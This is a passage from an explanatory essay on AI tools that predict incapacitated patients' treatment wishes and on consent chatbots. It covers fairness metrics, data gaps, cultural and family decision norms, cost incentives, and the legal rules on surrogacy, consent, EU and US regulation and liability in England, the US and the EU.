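### Equal accuracy and opposite errors

Computer scientists have proposed several tests of whether an algorithm treats groups fairly, but Ahmad argues that none is enough here. One test, demographic parity, requires the model to recommend DNR orders at the same rate for every group. If the groups want different things, the model can pass only by getting some patients' wishes wrong. Yet Ahmad's own suggested checks include keeping the gap between groups below 5%, which a model would fail if it correctly predicted a larger difference in preferences.

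Another test, equalised odds, lets recommendation rates differ between groups but requires each kind of mistake to be equally common in every group. The invented figures below show why this is better than comparing overall accuracy. Each group has 100 patients, half of whom would want treatment.

| What the patient wanted and what the model predicted | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted treatment, model predicted acceptance | 48 | 32 |
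| Did not want treatment, model predicted refusal | 32 | 48 |
| Did not want treatment, model predicted acceptance (overtreatment) | 18 | 2 |
| Wanted treatment, model predicted refusal (undertreatment) | 2 | 18 |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |

A developer who reported only the last row would conclude that the model served both groups equally well. But if doctors followed the model, 18 of the 50 people in group A who did not want treatment would get it, and 18 of the 50 in group B who wanted treatment would not. Checking for equalised odds would reveal this difference.

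A model can pass that test and still burden the groups differently. Suppose 80 of 100 people in group A want treatment, but only 20 of 100 in group B do. In both groups, the model is wrong about 20% of the people who want treatment and 20% of those who do not. Group A would have 16 cases of undertreatment and 4 of overtreatment, while group B would have 4 and 16. Whether this is fair depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

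Ahmad thinks a wrongful DNR recommendation is worse than a wrongful recommendation to treat, because death is irreversible while doctors and relatives can still review a decision to treat. Developers should therefore penalise it more heavily in training. This is a reasonable default in an emergency, when nobody knows anything about the patient, but as a general rule it builds in a moral view that some patients reject. As with the threshold for treatment, the patient's own view of the two mistakes should come first wherever there is evidence of it. Otherwise, developers should at least publish the penalty they chose. Ahmad's proposed "Moral Assumption Statement", a short note on the ethical trade-offs in a model's design, would require this.

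The tests also depend on developers knowing the right answer for each patient. Usually that answer is what a person said when a researcher asked her, alone, whether she would want a treatment. For a woman who thinks her children should decide together, neither "yes" nor "no" is right. A model could therefore have equal error rates while predicting everyone's answer to the wrong question. Ahmad instead asks, "Whose moral universe does the model inhabit?"

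Mistrust makes this question hard to answer even for one patient. Howard and colleagues cite research suggesting that some African American patients prefer aggressive care at the end of life partly because they do not trust staff to do everything for them. Ahmad would let a patient's cultural values influence a prediction but keep out the effects of biased record-keeping. A preference that grew out of past mistreatment does not fit clearly into either category. The model should probably still report it, because it is the patient's preference whatever its cause, and discounting it would give the patient's family a new reason to mistrust the hospital.

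### Patients with few records

Ahmad accepts that a model built on one patient's own data would do much better in this respect than one trained on a population. That advantage depends on how much data the patient left. S, at 26, probably left years of messages, while a retired farm worker who never used email might have left only a thin medical file and some birthday cards.

Formal planning is uneven too. McElfresh, Dooley and colleagues (2020) note in *Can an Algorithm be My Healthcare Proxy?* that Americans with less education or lower incomes, and those who are not white, are especially unlikely to take part in advance care planning. A P4 would therefore tend to have the most data on people who were already more likely to have a directive. For the others it would rely on its general training, so its prediction might sound like the farm worker but express the majority's opinion. Starke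 and Jox's warning in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* applies most strongly to these patients.

McElfresh and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary service called CareDecider. A woman in a coma after a car crash has almost no chance of cognitive recovery. She once told the service that she was strongly religious, and 97% of the strongly religious people in its database want life-sustaining treatment in all circumstances. Partly on this basis, CareDecider reports with 94% confidence that she would want tube feeding. But "strongly religious" may mean something different for her than for most people in the database. If they mainly belong to one church and she is a Buddhist, the 97% figure is weak evidence of what she would want, and her doctor cannot tell this from the 94% confidence score.

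In McElfresh and colleagues' other imaginary system, PrefList, similar software only chooses which planning questions to ask a patient, and doctors see just her answers. This is much safer because she speaks for herself. But they warn that if the training data all came from older white men, for example, the software might ask other people uninformative questions, and the bias would be harder to see.

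### Families, cultures and languages

Most participants in the P4 debate assume that the goal is to find one person's preference. Ahmad contrasts this with Confucian ethics, in which families usually decide together, and with Islamic ethics, which holds that life is a trust from God and that the patient, relatives and doctors should consult one another. Ahmad suggests that an AI surrogate in a Confucian setting might help relatives negotiate instead of predicting a single preference. Ahmad would also give Indigenous communities authority over how data from their people is used, which one patient's consent form does not provide.

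Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Research progress and implications of the application of large language model*, describe family-centred decision-making as a particular feature of Chinese healthcare and call for models that support the family's part in decisions. *A Large Language Model–Driven System for Advance Care Planning Training* (2026) describes a tool for Chinese health professionals. Family-centred norms influenced the tool's training data, its prompts and the way experts judged it, so the results may not carry over to countries with other norms. The same caution should apply to a P4 that developers tested on Americans and sold in China.

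A patient's country is still a poor guide to what that patient wants. In *Exploring the medical decision-making patterns and influencing factors* (2024), a survey of the Chinese public, 24.44% of responses favoured a decision by doctor, patient and family together, and 23.22% favoured one dominated by the doctor. More than half fell into neither category. *Factors underlying surrogate medical decision-making in middle eastern and east Asian women* (2020) concludes that guidelines based only on self-determination may fit these cultures poorly, but it also found women in both groups who put the patient's preferences first. Following Levy, Allen and colleagues add that Western patients usually consult their families too, and may be individualists mainly in theory.

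The study of Middle Eastern and East Asian women also found that how a woman preferred to make decisions for someone else could differ from how she wanted others to decide for her. A P4 that learned from how she handled her father's last illness might therefore misjudge how she wants others to decide for her.

Proponents can reply that the P4 would predict process preferences as well as treatment preferences, so it could report that a patient would want her eldest son to decide. This does much to fit the tool to family-centred cultures. It would not satisfy someone who thinks the family has a right to decide regardless of the patient's preferences, but Earp and colleagues note that the law in many countries does not recognise such a right.

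The language of a prompt can also change a prediction. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* (2026) reports that models rated depression as more severe, and were more likely to recommend a therapist, when given the same information in English instead of Chinese. Telling a model to answer as an average person from China brought its answers closer to Chinese values, but a P4 is supposed to represent a particular patient, who may not be average. For a bilingual patient, the clinician could ask the question in both languages and treat any difference between the answers as a sign that the prediction is unreliable.

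### Who saves money when the prediction is refusal

Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 surrogates. Five feared that hospitals would use a predictor to deny expensive care, while only one raised the possibility of bias against minorities. Fourteen of the 26 were African American, and the researchers cite evidence that African Americans are more likely to suspect healthcare systems of limiting treatment.

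Their fear is reasonable, because the financial case for a predictor rests partly on avoiding treatment. Earp and colleagues count prolonged hospital stays and unnecessary treatments among the costs that a P4 might reduce, and would welcome a formal cost–benefit analysis. Saving money on treatment that a patient would have refused is unobjectionable, but a false prediction of refusal saves just as much as a true one, so the mistake would not show up in a hospital's accounts. Where doctors earn more by treating, the incentive is to treat more, and Hubbard and Greenblum worried about a company that favoured expensive treatments.

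A model can pick up cost pressures without anyone intending it. Earp and colleagues mention insurance status among the characteristics a PPP might use. If uninsured people refuse intensive care in a survey for fear of leaving their families in debt, the model will associate being uninsured with wanting less treatment. It might then predict refusal for a patient whose bill a charity would have paid. Removing insurance status from the data would not fully solve this, because a postcode reveals much of the same information. Survey designers could do more by telling respondents to assume the treatment would be free, and then asking separately how much cost would matter to them.

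Howard and colleagues suggest that an independent board could oversee the development and use of predictors. Such a board should keep insurers and hospital finance departments from choosing the probability at which doctors stop treatment. It could also compare predictions for insured and uninsured patients with similar illnesses and similar stated values. If the model predicted refusal much more often for the uninsured, the board should suspend the model until its developers could explain why.

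## What the law allows and who answers for mistakes

A hospital could not let a model decide for S, even with an oversight board's approval, because the law gives that decision to people. In most American states her husband would have the authority, but in England neither he nor her parents would.

### Who decides for S

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* governs decisions for adults who lack capacity. An adult can appoint an attorney in advance to make her health decisions. The attorney must be an individual aged 18 or over, and can refuse life-sustaining treatment only if the document appointing the attorney expressly allows it. The Act gives next of kin no automatic authority. If there is no attorney or court-appointed deputy, the doctor or other professional responsible for a treatment usually decides about it, according to Medical Protection's guide for doctors, *Mental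 Capacity Act 2005* (2020).

The doctor must act in S's best interests, but this standard is closer to substituted judgment than its name suggests. The doctor must consider, as far as is "reasonably ascertainable", S's past and present wishes, especially anything relevant she wrote while she had capacity, and the beliefs and values likely to influence her decision. Where practicable and appropriate, the doctor must also consult anyone who cares for her or takes an interest in her welfare, but they cannot veto the decision.

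S's case would probably go to a judge. In *An NHS Trust v Y* (2018), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors can stop artificial feeding without going to court if they have followed the Act and the professional guidance and everyone agrees. If the family disagrees, as S's does, the doctors should apply to the Court of Protection.

American law varies by state. The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act (2023)* is a model statute that any state can adopt, and it replaces a 1993 version. Medical Futility Blog's *Utah Enacts Revised Uniform Health Care Decisions Act* (2025) reports that Utah was the second state to adopt it, after Delaware. According to BillSponsor's *Delaware Senate Bill 309*, Delaware's version widens the list of relatives and friends who can decide for a patient by default and adds ways to resolve disagreements. Utah's version also allows a physician to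 act as the default surrogate. Under the text published by Justia, this physician may rely on an ethics committee's view of the patient's best interest if the patient's wishes are unknown and can't reasonably be determined.

None of these laws lets software act as the decision-maker. Hubbard and Greenblum's proposal to give an algorithm sole authority would therefore need new legislation. Under present law, the person who decides could use a P4's prediction only as evidence.

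### How much a prediction would count

An English judge would want to see S's emails, because they are evidence of her wishes and values. The P4's output is an inference from those emails, so the judge would probably read the relevant ones first and then ask what the model added. Marchegiani asks much the same question.

A patient's own advance refusal binds doctors in England, but a refusal predicted by a personalised patient preference predictor (P4) would not bind anyone. An advance refusal of life-sustaining treatment must be in writing and signed in front of a witness. A document drafted by a P4 could meet these requirements if the patient signed it while she had capacity. She could also appoint an attorney and require the attorney to consult a P4, since the Mental Capacity Act 2005 allows conditions on the appointment.

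The words "reasonably ascertainable" could eventually make the P4 less optional than its proponents intend. Nobody now expects a doctor to read half a million words of email. But if a well-tested prediction became cheap and took an hour, a lawyer could argue that the patient's wishes were reasonably ascertainable, and that a doctor who never asked for a prediction had failed to consider them. A court might reject this argument, but a lawyer could make it without any new legislation.

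Some American states require strong evidence of a patient's wishes before anyone stops life support. In *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* (1990), the US Supreme Court allowed Missouri to require "clear and convincing" evidence that Nancy Cruzan, who was in a persistent vegetative state, would have wanted her tube feeding to stop. Missouri's highest court had found her remarks to a housemate too unreliable. Later that year, former colleagues reported other conversations with her, and a judge let her parents stop the feeding.

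"Clear and convincing" evidence has no agreed percentage, but the standard requires much more than "more likely than not". A 70% chance that S would refuse is unlikely to be enough by itself, and judges who distrust purely statistical evidence might give it little weight. But the Cruzan family succeeded by finding people who had heard Nancy talk about her wishes. Software that searched S's messages could help her family find similar witnesses, whose testimony would probably count for more than the prediction.

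### The surgeon's own duty to inform

When patients can decide for themselves, the main legal question is whether the surgeon must explain the operation personally. Pennsylvania changed its rule on this twice in four years. Megan Shinal needed an operation for a recurrent brain tumour. She discussed it with her surgeon, Steven Toms, and later asked his physician assistant more questions. The assistant also went through the consent form with her. During the operation, an injured artery bled, leaving her with brain damage and partial blindness. She sued, arguing that Toms had not properly explained a less aggressive, lower-risk operation. The trial judge let the jury consider what the assistant had told her, and the jury found for Toms.

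In 2017 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court voted four to three in *Shinal v. Toms* to order a new trial. It ruled that informed consent involves "a back-and-forth, face-to-face exchange" with the physician, who cannot delegate the duty to inform (quoted in Kramer and Tran, 2017, *Seismic Shift in Pennsylvania Medical Malpractice Informed Consent Cases*). The dissenters said the law did not support such a rule, according to the American Medical Association's *Informed consent ruling may have far-reaching negative impact*. Under *Shinal*, Jane's surgeon could not have relied on Consent-GPT to meet this duty, even if everything it told her was accurate.

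The legislature reversed this in 2021, and Stevens & Lee's *Back to 2017* presents the change as a return to the earlier position. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's amended *Medical Care Availability and Reduction of Error (MCARE) Act* (2021) lets a physician delegate consent to a "qualified practitioner". The term covers other physicians (including trainees), physician assistants, nurse practitioners, midwives and some registered nurses. The delegate must know the patient's condition and the procedure. If the patient asks for the physician, the physician must obtain consent.

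The list does not include software. A Pennsylvania hospital could give Jane the app as it might give her a leaflet, but a surgeon or qualified practitioner would still have to make sure she had the required information and get her consent. Under the statute, what a qualified practitioner told the patient is admissible as evidence that she was informed. The statute has no similar rule for an app's transcript, though a judge might admit the transcript on other grounds.

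Professional guidance in England lets surgeons delegate consent. The legal duty to inform patients comes from *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), in which the UK Supreme Court held that a doctor must take reasonable care to make sure the patient is aware of the material risks. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would think it significant, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would. The court added that bombarding a patient with technical information and getting a signature does not fulfil this duty.

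This test depends more on what the patient knows than on who told her, so it allows more use of an app than *Shinal* did. It also gives the surgeon a strong reason to check what the patient has understood. If the app never mentioned ectopic pregnancy and the surgeon didn't notice, Jane could sue over the omission just as she could if a junior doctor had made it. In Pennsylvania she would also have to prove that the missing information would have been a substantial factor in her decision.

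### Europe's rules on human oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them (current text in European Commission, *Article 14*). These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The developer must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the Act's term for over-reliance.

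Awareness of automation bias may not help much, since doctors trained to judge a model's advice still did worse when the advice was wrong. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on developers and does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of over-reliance. With a P4, the hospital controls much of the context, such as whether a family hears the prediction before or after giving its own view. The Act usually requires two competent people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for a prediction about life support.

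The oversight duty does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for a list of high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) includes medical devices among these products. The list of high-risk uses covers emergency triage and some decisions about access to public healthcare, but does not mention predicting patients' wishes. For a P4, the duty would therefore depend mainly on whether the software is a medical device.

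It is unclear whether a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) counts as a medical device under EU law. The law defines a device by the medical purpose its maker intends, such as diagnosing or treating disease, and a P4 predicts what a patient would want. But doctors would use the prediction to decide on treatment, and EU rules place software that informs such decisions in the highest risk class if a mistake could be fatal. A developer who marketed a P4 as a way for families to explore a relative's values might avoid the device rules, and the oversight duty that comes with them, even though doctors could use its predictions in life-or-death decisions.

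Timing creates another gap. Systems already on the market in August 2028 will fall under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly after that, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A developer could release a P4 early in 2028 and keep training an adapter for each new patient. It is unclear whether a new adapter would count as a significant change. The AI Act's treatment of devices could also change again, because the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), meant to simplify device law, would also amend the Act's list of product laws.

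If a European hospital uses Jane's app, people must be told that they are dealing with an AI system. This duty took effect on 2 August 2026.

### Health data and automated decisions

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), nobody may process health data without a specific exception. One exception is the patient's explicit consent, which S never gave. Another allows people bound to confidentiality to process data when necessary for her care. This exception fits her medical record well but her private messages less well, particularly where they reveal a friend's miscarriage, because the friend has rights over that information too. The GDPR does not protect the dead, so if S died, any protection for her data would have to come from national law, though the GDPR would still protect her friend's.

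The GDPR also restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect someone, and this might cover a P4 even though a person has the final say. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. If doctors and families almost always followed a P4, a lawyer could similarly argue that its prediction was the decision. The P4's legality might then depend on how people used it in practice, regardless of the hospital's policy. The exceptions for health data are narrow, and the obvious one for S is again explicit consent, which she never gave.

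The 2026 regulation makes it somewhat easier to check whether a model treats groups fairly. In exceptional cases, developers and hospitals may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or religion, to find and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. This would help them compare error rates, as Ahmad wants.

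### The American exemption, and tools for relatives

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), exempt software must support or provide recommendations to a healthcare professional. It must also let that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation itself. The FDA published its current guidance on 6 January 2026 and, according to FDA slides, reissued it on 29 January.

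A P4 that only S's doctor used might qualify, but only if the doctor could review the basis for its prediction. That is difficult when fine-tuning has spread the influence of S's emails across the model's parameters. Marchegiani's Retriever would make this review easier because it shows the emails themselves.

A P4 for S's husband would fall outside the exemption because he is not a healthcare professional. This affects the whole proposal, since relatives are among its main intended users. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's other device policies still apply to device software meant for patients or caregivers.

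Even if the P4 falls outside the exemption, it is a device only if it also meets the general definition, which covers products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A developer could argue that software reporting what S would want does none of these. That argument is reasonable for a tool that describes her values, but weaker for one that recommends stopping her feeding. Similarly, Jane's app is unlikely to be a device if it only provides general education about an operation, but it might be one if it calculates her personal risk and recommends a treatment.

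### Responsibility for one wrong prediction

Bioethicists have written much less about liability than about autonomy. Refolo and colleagues reviewed 16 publications on AI predictors to prepare for legal analysis. Eight were commentaries, and ten appeared in one journal. Their summary of objections includes bias, privacy and the loss of human involvement, but not who should pay when a prediction is wrong. They left the legal questions to a later study.

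Stephan's case shows how responsibility for a mistake might be shared. Suppose he is in an English hospital, and a P4 trained on his old posts gives a 78% chance that he would refuse the amputation. His doctor follows the prediction without calling Emily, his support worker, and Stephan dies of sepsis. Emily later explains that he had wanted to live and had been asking about prosthetic legs.

The doctor is the most exposed to liability. Emily was involved in Stephan's care, so the doctor had to consult her if that was practicable and appropriate. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* protects a doctor who reasonably believes that a decision is in the patient's best interests, but not one who is negligent. A doctor who had an hour to spare and relied on posts from five years earlier would have a poor defence. If the doctor had asked Stephan's relatives, checked the dates and had no way of knowing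 about Emily, the belief might have been reasonable even though it was wrong.

The hospital would normally answer for its employee's negligence. It could also be at fault itself if it bought an untested model or set up the display so that doctors could not see how old the data were.

Pennsylvania law gives hospitals more protection on informed consent. Post & Schell, a law firm, quotes an earlier ruling that a hospital is not liable for a physician's failure to obtain informed consent, because the hospital lacks control over how the physician obtains it. A hospital that chose Consent-GPT and required surgeons to use it would have much more control. Jane's lawyer could argue that the reason for the rule no longer applied.

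A developer's liability depends on the country. Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, software counts as a product. An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the developer was careless. A court can presume a defect if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. The directive does not apply in England, where it is less certain that software alone counts as a product.

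Even under the directive, a wrong prediction alone would not prove a defect. A well-calibrated model that gives each of 100 patients a 78% chance of refusing should be wrong for 22 of them. Stephan's family would have to show that the model was wrong more often than its percentages implied, or that the developer failed to warn doctors that its data stopped five years ago. The missing warning would be much easier to prove, because testing the percentages requires results from many patients, which only the developer or the hospital is likely to have.

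Stephan's relatives would face little legal liability. In England they had no authority to decide unless he had appointed one of them. American states generally protect surrogates who act in good faith. This seems right, since relatives cannot be expected to audit a model, but it leaves most of the risk with a doctor who may be no better able to audit it.

The law also treats the two possible mistakes differently. Families can usually sue over a death caused by negligence, but courts have been more reluctant to compensate someone for being kept alive against their wishes. In *Anderson v. St. Francis-St. George Hospital* (1996), a nurse had revived a man despite his do-not-resuscitate order, and the Ohio Supreme Court refused to count his continued life as an injury that deserved damages. Regardless of what the patient wanted, fear of lawsuits may therefore push hospitals towards treatment,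 while the savings from a predicted refusal push them away from it.

### What is in use, and a draft will from Abu Dhabi

Refolo and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that nobody had developed a working prototype for predicting patients' preferences in clinical practice. In October of that year, the news report about Ahmad's plan found no hospital using an AI surrogate. Prototypes such as the one in Singapore have since appeared. Consent tools are further along, since doctors have used language models with real patients in the Shanghai and Berlin studies.

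A hospital could introduce such tools in stages, with a clinician checking every output at first and only a sample later. This could work for Jane's app, because a surgeon who reads the first 50 transcripts can tell whether the explanations were right. It would work less well for a P4, because a doctor who approved 50 predictions about patients like S would have no independent way of knowing which were correct.

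A draft will from Abu Dhabi would give a chatbot a role much like the P4's. Khaleej Times' *UAE mother writes ChatGPT into will to guide son's upbringing* (2026) describes a mother who wants her son's guardians to consult a chatbot, currently ChatGPT, if she dies while he is young. They would do so before major decisions, including those about his schooling and any non-urgent medical treatment. The guardians would give it a written record of her values and the facts of the situation, then decide for themselves. They would also have to give the boy's own wishes more weight as he grew up. The will was not yet registered, and no court had approved it.

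The draft requires guardians to record their consultations and give reasons when they depart from the chatbot's answer. Rahimzadeh feared this kind of burden for relatives who reject a P4. But the draft also gives the chatbot no authority over the child, and it bars anyone from presenting the chatbot as speaking for the mother or knowing what she would have decided. A P4 could easily meet the first condition. The second is harder because a P4 is meant to estimate what the patient would have decided, and a tired family may mistake the estimate for the patient's own answer.
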